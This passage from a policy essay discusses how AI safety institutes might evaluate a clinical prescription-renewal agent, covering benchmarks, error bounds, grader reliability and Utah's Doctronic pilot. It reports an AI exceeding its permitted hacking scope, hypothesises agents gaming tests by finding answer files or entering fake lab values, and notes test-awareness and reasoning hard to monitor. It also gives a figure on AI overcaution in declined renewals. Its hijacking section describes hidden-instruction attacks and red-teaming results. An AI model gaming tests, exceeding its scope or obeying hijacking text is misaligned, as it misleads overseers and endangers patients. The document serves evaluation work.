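No institute has published a review of a clinical system in use. An institute may have helped a hospital or regulator in private, as CAISI does with developers, and outsiders would not know. But a hospital that wants to buy a renewal agent today cannot consult an institute's review of one.

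## What can an institute test without entering a hospital?

An institute can test the base model and a copy of the vendor's agent on its own computers, using invented patients. HIPAA does not apply to invented patients' records, so the institute needs only the cooperation of the model's developer and the vendor, or of the vendor alone if the model is open-weight. These tests are good at finding common faults but much worse at showing that a dangerous fault is rare.

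### How the test would work

For the prescription-renewal agent, the institute would start with the base model. It could give the model a medication list and an interaction warning, ask for a draft, and check whether the draft includes the warning. To test what the vendor's software does when the interaction checker times out, the institute would also need the vendor's instructions, tool connections and built-in checks, in the version that hospitals use.

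The institute would then choose test cases, ideally mixing routine renewals with planted hazards, such as spironolactone added three weeks ago with no potassium result since, two patients with the same name, or a checker that returns nothing. For each case, physicians would write down in advance what the agent must and must not do.

The agent also needs a record system to work in. Many hospital systems exchange data in a standard format called FHIR, and free FHIR server software exists. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) starts a fresh server for every task, loads one patient's record and deletes everything afterwards, so that nothing carries over to the next run. It uses de-identified Stanford records with altered dates and values. An institute could instead write its own patient records, or look at *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), an open benchmark of patient records that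 physicians have validated.

Invented records need some of the easily misread entries that real ones contain. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), a test of agents that search charts, gives two examples. A medication request in a FHIR record shows that someone ordered a drug, not that the patient received it, and a test result may be marked as entered in error. If the renewal agent treated a potassium result marked this way as valid, it could skip the blood test. Testing the agent only on records without such entries would not expose this fault.

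The simulated server should also reject bad orders, as a real one would. MedAgentBench, an earlier Stanford test, confirms any order the software can read and saves none of them. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' orders against the record server and found that some went to an address the server rejects, although the benchmark had told the agent that the order succeeded.

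The institute would run every case several times, because an agent can act differently on identical inputs and a single run cannot measure that variation. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each of 50 tasks five times. The larger of the two small open-weight models they tested, on a setting that allows some randomness, placed at least one order in 43 tasks. In all 43, the orders differed between runs, and in 26 of them the agent placed an order on some runs and none on others. The best current models are far stronger than these two, so the rates do not carry over to them.

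A program can do much of the grading by checking whether the record now contains a 30-day renewal and a request for a blood test, and whether the agent looked for a potassium result first. A physician or a second AI model has to grade the written explanation. The institute would then publish the number of patients, runs and serious errors, the uncertainty in the results, and the version and settings of the agent it tested.

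### Current medical tests and scores

The best-known conversation tests come from OpenAI. For the first, HealthBench, 262 doctors helped write 5,000 health scenarios in 2025, with about 48,000 grading criteria. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked the answers instead of the doctors, and it agreed with doctors about as often as they agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

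HealthBench Professional, which followed in 2026, uses clinicians' conversations. Becker's reports in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that about a third come from physicians trying to find the models' weaknesses, and that the hardest are overrepresented. Physicians who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 63.4%, compared with 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

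OpenAI wrote this test, ran it, used its own model as the grader and sells the model that scored highest. An institute could check the results more independently. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* already lets anyone run the original test in the British government's open evaluation software.

The jump from 48.1 to 59.0 is a good reason to test the product as well as the model. But specialised products do not always score higher than general models. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which GPT scored 88.0% on realistic healthcare scenarios, while the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

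Tests in simulated records are closer to the renewal agent's work because the agent has to place orders. MedAgentBench has 300 tasks and 100 patient profiles, and the best model in the first round completed 70% of the tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*. Most of the benchmark's tasks need only one step, such as finding a laboratory value.

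PhysicianBench is harder. Its 100 tasks come from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice, and they take 27 tool calls on average. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks, which Liu and colleagues divided into 670 checkpoints to show where an agent went wrong. The two leading models seldom reached an outright wrong conclusion. More often they left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. They also tended to describe the correct action in a note without placing the order. In the lisinopril case, an agent making this mistake would tell the physician about a blood test that nobody had ordered.

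Three other tests show how much the score depends on the task. Vals AI's *MedScribe* (2026) covers doctors' paperwork. *TeleMedBench* (2026) simulates online consultations and scores diagnosis and medication separately. *KlinikeBench* (2026) passes a model only if it reaches the right diagnosis, takes every necessary clinical action and asks every essential question.

| Test | What the AI does | Recent result |
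|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | Answers clinicians' questions | GPT-6 Astra: 63.4% |
| MedScribe | Writes clinical paperwork | Claude Opus 5.5: 91.4% |
| *TeleMedBench* | Conducts a consultation | Claude Opus 5.5: 77 for diagnosis, 50 for medication |
| *KlinikeBench* | Works through a case, strict pass | Claude Opus 5: 29.4% |
| PhysicianBench | Completes a long task in a patient's record | GPT-5.5: 46% on one run, 28% on all three |

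The PhysicianBench results date from May 2026, and newer models would probably do better. But the low medication score in TeleMedBench comes from a current model, and the renewal agent handles only medication.

### Resistance to hidden instructions

The institutes have more experience testing for "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a document, and the agent obeys them. A renewal agent reads patients' messages and outside letters, so it is exposed to this.

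One attempt per attack is too few. In the American institute's early experiments, repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. CAISI later compared Chinese and American models in a simulated environment. NIST reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. On one task the rates were 37% and 4% respectively, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

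The American models were also vulnerable to hijacking. CAISI and UK AISI helped to analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model was hijacked at least once. Failure rates differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always more resistant.

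CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how an institute can do such a test alone. CAISI downloaded the model, ran it as an agent in a simulated office with synthetic emails, calendars and documents, and tried 31 publicly known attacks. None succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to devise new attacks, and GLM-5.2 withstood more of them than other open-weight models did, but fewer than closed American models did. An institute could use the same method with a simulated patient portal instead of an office, though it would need medical knowledge to do so.

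### What a clean result proves

Suppose the institute runs the renewal agent 300 times and finds no serious error. The true error rate could still be well above zero.

Let *p* be the fraction of renewals in which the agent makes a serious error. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher error rate, the tester would have seen at least one error more than 95% of the time. So:

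(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

| Independent runs with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Expected errors in a million renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

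The last column gives the upper bound on errors, not the expected number. An agent that passes all 300 runs may make far fewer than 10,000 errors in a million renewals, but the test cannot rule out a number close to that. A single error in the 300 runs would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6%.

In a small real example from Bellibatlu and colleagues, one model on its least random setting ordered something in 20 tasks. In those tasks, it never placed an order on some runs and omitted it on others, but the 95% interval for the rate of such inconsistency still extended to 16%.

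A tester can learn more from each run by concentrating on dangerous cases. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 involves a dangerous interaction. A random sample of 30,000 renewals would contain about 30 of them. If the institute instead writes 300 different dangerous cases and the agent handles them all, the agent probably misses no more than 1% of such interactions, or 10 per million renewals. This takes a hundredth as many runs as the random sample.

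But the institute would need information from hospitals or pharmacies to know that the true frequency is one in 1,000. The calculation also covers only the dangers that the institute thought of. It does not work for hijacking, because an attacker does not choose cases at random and will keep using whichever message worked.

### Why repeated runs are not independent

The easiest way to reach 30,000 runs is to write 300 patient cases and run the agent 100 times on each. This does not justify the 0.01% bound, because repeating these cases will not reveal whether the agent fails on a type of patient the institute left out.

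NIST's report AI 800-3, which CAISI and another NIST laboratory published in February 2026, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the exact questions in a test, while "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises the report. Running the agent 100 times on each of the 300 patients in the test gives a precise figure for those patients. A hospital wants to know how the agent would perform on its own patients, which is a matter of generalized accuracy, and the uncertainty there is larger.

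The report also separates variation in results caused by differences between questions from variation caused by inconsistent answers to the same question. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. The models tended to get a given word problem about simple tables consistently right or consistently wrong, but they were more likely to get the same logic problem right on one run and wrong on the next.

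A hospital would care whether the renewal agent's failures are predictable. If the agent fails every time on patients with kidney disease, the hospital can send those patients to a human. It can't do that if the agent fails occasionally on any kind of patient, because it wouldn't know which patients to send.

Survey statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent cases a clustered sample is worth. With 300 patients and 100 runs each, it is 30,000 / (1 + 99*r*), where *r* is the share of the variation that lies between patients:

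- If *r* is 0, so that patients make no difference, all 30,000 runs count.
- If *r* is 0.1, they are worth about 2,750 independent runs, and the upper bound is about 0.11%, or 1,100 errors in a million.
- If *r* is 1, so that every patient gives the same result each time, they are worth only 300.

A test without errors contains no variation, so the tester cannot estimate *r* from it. The cautious choice is to count patients rather than runs, which brings the bound back to 1%.

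Even different patients may not be independent if the tester wrote them from the same template. *PatientFlowSynth* has 18,000 tasks, but they come from 225 patients and 18 templates. If an agent made no errors, 3/*n* would give an upper bound on its error rate of 0.017% for 18,000 independent tasks and 1.3% for 225 independent patients. If errors depended entirely on the template, the bound would be about 15%.

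NIST recommends considering a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model together. When its assumptions hold, this method often gives narrower error margins than simple averages. NIST tried it on 22 leading AI models and three general, non-medical benchmarks.

### Agents that cheat or recognise a test

These calculations assume that the agent behaves in the test as it would at work, but some agents don't keep to the task they are given. One OpenAI evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. In a medical test, an agent might find the file of correct answers or enter a required potassium result itself when the record has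 none. An institute therefore has to isolate the test environment and review what the agent did, even on the runs it passed.

An agent may also work out that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses models that reason about how they will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI later added to the card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". In tests that asked the model to evade monitoring, OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

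Nobody has shown that renewal agents are more careful with invented patients than with real ones, but this would be hard to rule out because invented patients can be easy to spot. A record with one medication list, four blood results and no spelling mistakes does not look like a real 71-year-old's record.

### Computing power and settings

An agent's score also depends on how much computing the tester allows, because models can spend more or less effort on a problem before they act. Developers often publish their best result. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, for example, are "the maximum at any effort". A vendor that pays for every step may choose a cheaper setting.

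A higher effort setting does not always improve a model's scores. In *TeleMedBench*, GPT-6 Astra scored 67 for diagnosis and 43 for medication on the "high" setting, but 64 and 40 on "max". With more effort, Claude Opus 5 gained three points on diagnosis but lost one on medication. Some of these differences could be chance, but a tester still cannot assume that the most expensive setting is the safest, and would have to test the one the vendor sells.

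An agent's score depends on how repeated attempts are counted. On PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 scored 46% on a single attempt, 57% if one success in three attempts was enough, and 28% if all three had to succeed. A developer could truthfully advertise the 57% score, but the 46% score is more relevant to a patient, who gets only one attempt.

The software around the model can also change the result. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, completed 91% of the tasks in a later version of MedAgentBench that gave agents a memory, worked examples and easier tools. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that its developer recommended. CAISI also tends to get lower scores than other evaluators on a well-known programming test, and thinks the likely reasons are its prompts, surrounding software and limits on how much text a model can generate.

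Two institutes could therefore publish different scores for the same renewal agent without either making a mistake. They might also use different graders. GPT-4.1 graded the original HealthBench, while the version in the British government's software uses the smaller GPT-4o mini by default. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft of common practices for automated tests. The international network's joint tests have the same purpose. Until institutes agree on methods, a hospital should compare two agents only if the same body tested both in the same way.

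### Graders that miss errors

No institute could pay physicians to read 30,000 runs, so AI models would have to do some of the grading. The most useful evidence on how well they grade comes from *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026). Ghafouri copied correct MedAgentBench runs and put one deliberate error in each copy, such as a wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a missing laboratory check. Six open-weight models then graded 416 faulty copies and the correct originals.

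When the graders were given only the agent's final answer, they could not tell faulty runs from correct ones, and they flagged more than half of the correct runs as unsafe. They did much better when given the agent's actions and the record system's replies, but still struggled when the agent misreported a clinical value. In 9 of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri examined, the grader had detected that the value contradicted the record and passed the run anyway. MedGemma, a model with medical training, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while its general-purpose counterpart missed none.

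Ordinary software can also miss errors when it grades an agent. MedAgentBench's grader passed all 38 runs from which Ghafouri had removed a required laboratory check, the same omission as in the lisinopril case. If the institute used this grader on 30,000 renewals, a clean result would put no upper bound on the number of missing potassium tests, because the grader cannot detect them.

A majority vote of the six models caught 87% of the errors, and adding a rule-based checker raised that to 97%. If a tester knows what share of errors a grader catches, they can correct for the ones it misses. For a grader that catches 87%, the ceiling on the error rate after 30,000 clean runs would rise from 100 errors in a million runs to about 115. This correction assumes that real errors resemble the planted ones.

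The graders also raise false alarms. If 1% of runs contained an error, a physician would have to check four of the strongest grader's warnings, on average, to find one real error. Larger commercial models might grade better than the six in the study, but an institute would need to plant its own errors to find out.

### From test scores to patients

High test scores may not lead to good care. In the Oxford experiment on medical advice, the problem was partly how people used the chatbots' answers. Tests with a simulated patient that always reports symptoms clearly would not have exposed this.

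Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that field reports increasingly show a gap between agents' benchmark scores and their results in use. Their own study tested 14 leading models on accuracy and twelve measures of reliability, but they call the findings preliminary, and the study used only a few benchmarks, which were not specifically medical. Nobody has established how many points on PhysicianBench or TeleMedBench correspond to one fewer injured patient. An institute could fairly report that an agent dropped 2% of the warnings in its test, but not that the agent would harm 2% of patients, since a physician or pharmacist might catch some of the errors.

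### Faults that hospitals share

The strongest argument for testing outside hospitals is that many hospitals may use the same model, and so have the same fault. Suppose an update to a popular base model makes renewal agents drop one interaction warning in 50. Across a million renewals with warnings, they would drop 20,000. A hospital that sees 20 such warnings a month would lose about one every two and a half months on average, and its staff might never notice, or might put each case down to bad luck. A laboratory test with 300 independent cases would have only about a 0.2% chance of showing no dropped warnings.

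The 300 cases are therefore plenty to catch a fault of this size, even though they could not prove the agent safe. The institute could also run them on the old and new versions of the model and compare the results patient by patient, which removes some of the uncertainty about whether the patients are typical. Weak transfer matters less here, because a large increase in dropped warnings is a reason to delay an update even if nobody can predict how many injuries it would cause.

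CAISI has already found shared faults in a product this way, without needing any of the product's users to give it access. In 2025 it found two new security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and showed that an attack using them would succeed about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to brainai-pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which relays the company's account.

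Models from different developers can also share faults. CAISI found that some families of attacks in the hijacking competition worked on many models and in many settings, and that attacks that beat the most resistant models were especially likely to beat weaker ones. CAISI is to receive data from the competition, including the attackers' strategies. It could try the same attacks on a dozen vendors' renewal agents in a simulated portal and tell each vendor privately which attacks succeeded.

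## What can be checked only where the agent is in use?

An institute can test a copy of the prescription-renewal agent thoroughly and still know little about the version a particular hospital runs. The hospital decides what the agent can access, connects it to its own records and treats its own patients. Its physicians may read the agent's drafts closely or hardly at all.

| What an outside test leaves out | Example | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
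|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and prompts | The hospital tells the agent to keep its notes under 40 words, and the warning gets cut | Settings, prompt history, agent logs | Hospital, sometimes the vendor |
| The record system | An outside laboratory's potassium results arrive as scanned pages that the agent cannot search | Agent logs set beside the patient's record | Hospital |
| Patients | Many have kidney disease, so dangerous interactions are common | Diagnoses, blood results, later hospital admissions | Hospital, other hospitals, insurers |
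| Changes after updates | The developer replaces the base model overnight | Version history, logs from before and after, incident reports | Developer, vendor, hospital |
| How closely staff check | A physician approves each draft in four seconds | Override rates, review times, edits | Hospital or vendor |

Outcomes are the hardest evidence to get. If the woman on lisinopril develops an abnormal heart rhythm, an ambulance may take her to a different hospital. That hospital will record the emergency and her high potassium, but the agent's renewal of her prescription will be in a separate log, so somebody has to connect the two records.

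The mix of patients can matter more than the quality of the software. Suppose the agent misses 2% of dangerous interactions wherever it runs. If one renewal in 1,000 involves such an interaction, the agent will miss one interaction in every 50,000 renewals. In a kidney clinic where one renewal in 50 involves one, it will miss 20 in every 50,000.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already had this problem with a much simpler product. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered its customers a model that scored each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

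In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside validation of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They found that the model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning hospitals should do before switching the model on.

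Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. That probably makes it fit each hospital better, but it also makes a test of one hospital's version weak evidence of how well another's works.

In 2024, a second Michigan group, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, found a less obvious fault in the original version. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when it used data from the whole stay, but only 53% of the time when it used data from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent skill seems to have come from picking up signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. The researchers could not have found this without the hospital's timestamps. A renewal agent could get undeserved credit in the same way if it requested blood tests mainly for patients whose cardiologists had already ordered them.

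### Britain's AI Airlock

The MHRA studies such problems with the companies concerned through its AI Airlock programme, which it started in April 2024. The Airlock is a "regulatory sandbox", a controlled setting where regulators and companies try out products and rules together. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care and the government's Regulatory Innovation Office backed Phase 2, and the department is funding a third phase for three years from April 2026.

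Phase 2 drew 51 applications, about three-quarters of them from very small or small companies. The MHRA chose seven products:

- TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts the notes;
- Nu and Aegis, a conversational and monitoring system for people losing weight, from the company Numan;
- Safe Summarisation, NHS England's tool for writing discharge summaries;
- Eye2Gene, which helps to identify genetic eye disease;
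- DeepX AI, which sorts skin lesions by cancer risk;
- PANProfiler Colorectal and Octopath, which read tissue slides.

None of these is much like the renewal agent. Only TORTUS, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler went through technical tests, which lasted about five months. Expert workshops covered the other four. The MHRA uses "real-world" to describe tests that run on past or synthetic data, separately from patients' care. The Airlock is therefore closer to a clinic than a laboratory test is, but it does not measure harm to patients. The technology department that houses the UK AI Security Institute has a seat on the Airlock's board, but the MHRA does not list the institute itself among the participants.

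The most useful figures come from tests of TORTUS, which documents consultations. A language model used for this can also suggest a diagnosis that nobody made. Testers detected possible output outside the product's intended purpose in about 39% of real-world notes without active guardrails and in 20% with them. Such output could bring a note-taking product under medical device law.

The tests also showed that a laboratory result can mislead. TORTUS used a safeguard called the Context Guardrail to stop people from manipulating the model with hostile instructions. It greatly reduced drift in virtual tests, where testers attacked the system, but had no significant effect in real-world conditions, because users were not attacking it. A second safeguard, which removes invented content, worked in both settings, so it probably accounts for more of the fall from 39% to 20%.

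A product's purpose can also change gradually, even if the model works as intended. Each feature of Numan's system looked low-risk on its own, but workshop participants saw the system as closer to a medical device than a wellness app once it combined a memory of the patient's history with personal explanations of blood results. The same could happen to a renewal agent if its vendor added a symptom checker and, a few months later, a dose calculator.

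The Airlock's pilot year included a workshop on hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes the test case, SmartGuideline, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from official British guidelines. SmartGuideline produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests, while GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, produced six in 80. But SmartGuideline wrongly reported 35 times that it had too little information to answer, which GPT-4o never did.

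Participants argued that omitting information can do as much harm as inventing it, particularly if the clinician does not know that anything is missing. The renewal agent's worst fault is that it omits the potassium warning, and its vendor could make this fault more common even while eliminating hallucinations.

### Are physicians still reading the drafts?

The Airlock's experts also warned that human oversight may weaken with familiarity. TORTUS reached a precision of 0.989 in real-world conditions, so roughly one item in 90 was wrong. Workshop delegates thought that clinicians who see good output every day would check it less carefully and miss the remaining errors. This is plausible, but the Airlock did not measure clinicians' attention. The MHRA treats the concern as a reason to monitor oversight throughout a product's life, and suggests review time and the depth of clinicians' edits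 as indirect signs of how carefully they check.

If physicians change only 1% of the renewal agent's drafts, the agent may be excellent or the physicians may have stopped reading them. A hospital could find out which by having a second physician review a random sample of the drafts without knowing what the first decided.

Suppose second reviewers find serious errors in 30 of 1,000 drafts, and the original physicians had corrected ten of them. The physicians caught a third of the errors, and 20 reached patients. A year later, after an update, reviewers find errors in 15 of 1,000 drafts, of which the physicians had corrected three. Physicians now catch only a fifth of the errors, so oversight has weakened, but 12 errors reach patients instead of 20. A hospital that tracked only the catch rate would conclude that care had got worse.

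A hospital could also test its physicians with planted errors, much as airports test X-ray screeners by inserting images of fake weapons among the real luggage. It could put a few invented patients with dangerous drafts into the physicians' queue, as long as its software stopped the fake prescriptions before they reached a pharmacy. An institute could write the cases, but only the hospital could put them in the queue.

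### Utah's prescription pilot

The real product closest to the renewal agent is in Utah, where the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions online. Lisinopril and spironolactone are both on its original list of about 190 permitted drugs.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how the software renews a prescription. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network, then asks her about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent laboratory tests. If the case fits the guidelines, the software renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

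In the lisinopril case, the network might reveal the spironolactone, but the process relies on the patient to report whether anyone had tested her potassium. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to a patient's existing health record in the pilot. The State of Utah's slides for its medical board, *Healthcare AI*, list better record requirements among the pilot's improvements.

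The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Division of Professional Licensing supervise the pilot. The Office can relax state rules for one company for a limited time. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). CAISSI is not a party to the agreement.

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for an immediate suspension. The state declined a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), and has since set up a joint working group with the board.

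Under the original terms, a physician had to check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would check every renewal afterwards. After that, they would review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 renewals of its own, and the office must approve the move to the second phase.

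If 250 independent renewals contained no serious error, the 3/*n* rule would put a 95% upper bound of 1.2% on the serious error rate, or 12,000 in a million renewals. Another 1,000 renewals without a serious error would lower the bound to 0.24%. Counting renewals separately for each medication group is an improvement, because 250 error-free renewals of allergy tablets are almost no evidence about blood thinners. But even 250 renewals of heart drugs might include no patient with a dangerous potassium problem.

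Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. When the AI declined to renew, physicians judged it overly cautious in 31% of cases.

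The 97% figure favors Doctronic because it counts a split decision as agreement. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected, so if a patient forgot to mention a kidney problem, the AI and the physician could agree and both be wrong.

Utah's agreement with Legion Health, which also renews prescriptions with AI, requires an agreement rate above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. Doctronic's original agreement uses the same kind of measure but sets no pass mark, and Doctronic's early results would have fallen short of Legion's thresholds.

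The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as posing moderate risk at most. An outside team that attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thinks typical users are unlikely to come to harm. The state has also started an independent evaluation. A physician still approved every renewal at the time, so these results come from the AI and a physician working together, and nobody yet knows how the AI would perform alone.

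Utah is expanding the programme anyway. In October it approved three more health pilots, some of which could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). New proposals will also go to state-approved outside technical evaluators. CAISSI could offer to be one, and would then see a clinical agent in use without any new federal law.

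### How many cases reveal a rise in errors?

Suppose an update raises the renewal agent's rate of serious errors from 1% to 1.5%. A hospital compares a sample of renewals from before the update with an equally large one from after it. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The standard formula for the size of each sample is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

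*p*₁ is the old error rate, 0.01, and *p*₂ is the new one, 0.015. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The part in square brackets is about 0.0247, and the difference squared is 0.000025. Dividing the first by the second gives 987, and multiplying that by 7.84, the square of 1.96 + 0.84, gives about 7,700.

The hospital therefore needs about 7,700 renewals from before the update and 7,700 from after it. It would expect about 77 serious errors in the first sample and 116 in the second. If the agent handles 50 renewals a day, the second sample takes five months to collect. Physicians would need 770 hours to judge all 15,400 cases at three minutes each.

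Reviewing a tenth of the renewals, the upper end of Utah's monthly sample, saves labour but takes longer. The hospital would need 77,000 renewals after the update to get 7,700 reviewed ones, which would take more than four years. By then the update would have caused about 385 extra serious errors, and the base model would probably have changed several times.

Twenty hospitals that pooled their cases could collect the second sample in eight days, which is a good reason to let a national body coordinate monitoring of a shared base model. Pooling works less well for detecting a fault in one hospital's settings, because cases from the other 19 would dilute the evidence of it.

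A faster method is to run the old and new versions on the same stored cases. In the best case, where the new version repeats all the old errors and adds some of its own, about 1,600 cases would be enough. The hospital could do this before accepting the update, so no patient would be exposed to it. Under Safe Summarisation's similar plan in the Airlock, a proposed change to its prompts or base model did not go ahead if it failed a set check. But the hospital cannot learn from stored cases how physicians will react to the new version's drafts.

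A hospital also has to decide which changes matter. The MHRA warns that a statistically detectable change may have no clinical importance, and a good overall average can hide poor results in one group of patients. Octopath's sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, was about 91% but varied noticeably from week to week as the mix of patients changed. If a hospital raised an alarm at every such change, staff would soon start ignoring the alarms.

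### Harm that nobody reports

In 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-4, a report on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems in general after deployment. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service runs reliably, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects. Hospital IT departments already watch for outages and break-ins, but this would not normally catch a missed potassium warning, which belongs to the first area, or a physician who has stopped reading the agent's output, which belongs to the third. The report is not a standard, so a hospital cannot be found in breach of it.

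Incident reports are supposed to catch what monitoring misses, but someone has to suspect the software before filing one. An abnormal heart rhythm in a 71-year-old has many possible causes, and the emergency physician may not know that an agent renewed her tablets. Utah partly addresses this with a simple requirement that Doctronic mark AI-generated renewals so that pharmacists can recognise them. A similar mark in the patient's health record would help the emergency department.

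People also need to know where to report problems. Britain's Yellow Card scheme takes reports about medical software and AI as well as drugs, but participants in the MHRA hallucination workshop thought many clinicians might not know this. British rules on post-market surveillance now require manufacturers to monitor their products more actively. But the rules are still designed for devices that fail in distinct, noticeable events, whereas a language model may get slightly worse every week.

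If the agent counts as a device, an American hospital must report deaths and serious injuries the agent may have caused, but it can choose whether to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. The FDA may therefore never learn of the dangerous lisinopril renewal if a pharmacist catches it, even though such near misses are the best early warning of a fault. Utah's agreement covers adverse outcomes whether or not the FDA considers the product a device, but Doctronic must report only those "of which Participant becomes aware".

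Even perfect incident reports would not give an error rate. Ten reports could come from 5,000 renewals or five million, and only the hospital or vendor knows which.

### Tests on data that stay in the hospital

An institute can sometimes learn from patients' records without having a copy of them. CAISSI has an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source software for studying data that remain with their owner. The tester sends a program to the data's owner, who runs it and returns only the approved results.

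For the renewal agent, the institute could write a program that finds every lisinopril renewal for a patient who also takes spironolactone. The program would count how many of these renewals had a recent potassium result, and how often the agent requested a test when there was none. The institute would first test the program on invented records. The hospital's privacy officer would then read the code, run it on the real logs and release the totals. The hospital would withhold very small totals, such as one patient, because they could identify someone.

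This could remove much of the difficulty of finding a lawful way to move identifiable records to CAISSI. It would also suit pooled monitoring, since 20 hospitals could run the same program and each send back its totals. A hospital could compare two model versions on stored cases in the same way, if the vendor supplied both.

The institute would still have to trust that the logs were complete. It would also see only what it had thought to count, while a tester who can read 50 full logs may notice something strange that no program was written to find. The agreement with OpenMined does not give CAISSI access to any hospital, so each one would have to agree to run the program.

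### Invitation or inspection power

A willing hospital could let an institute do nearly everything described above.

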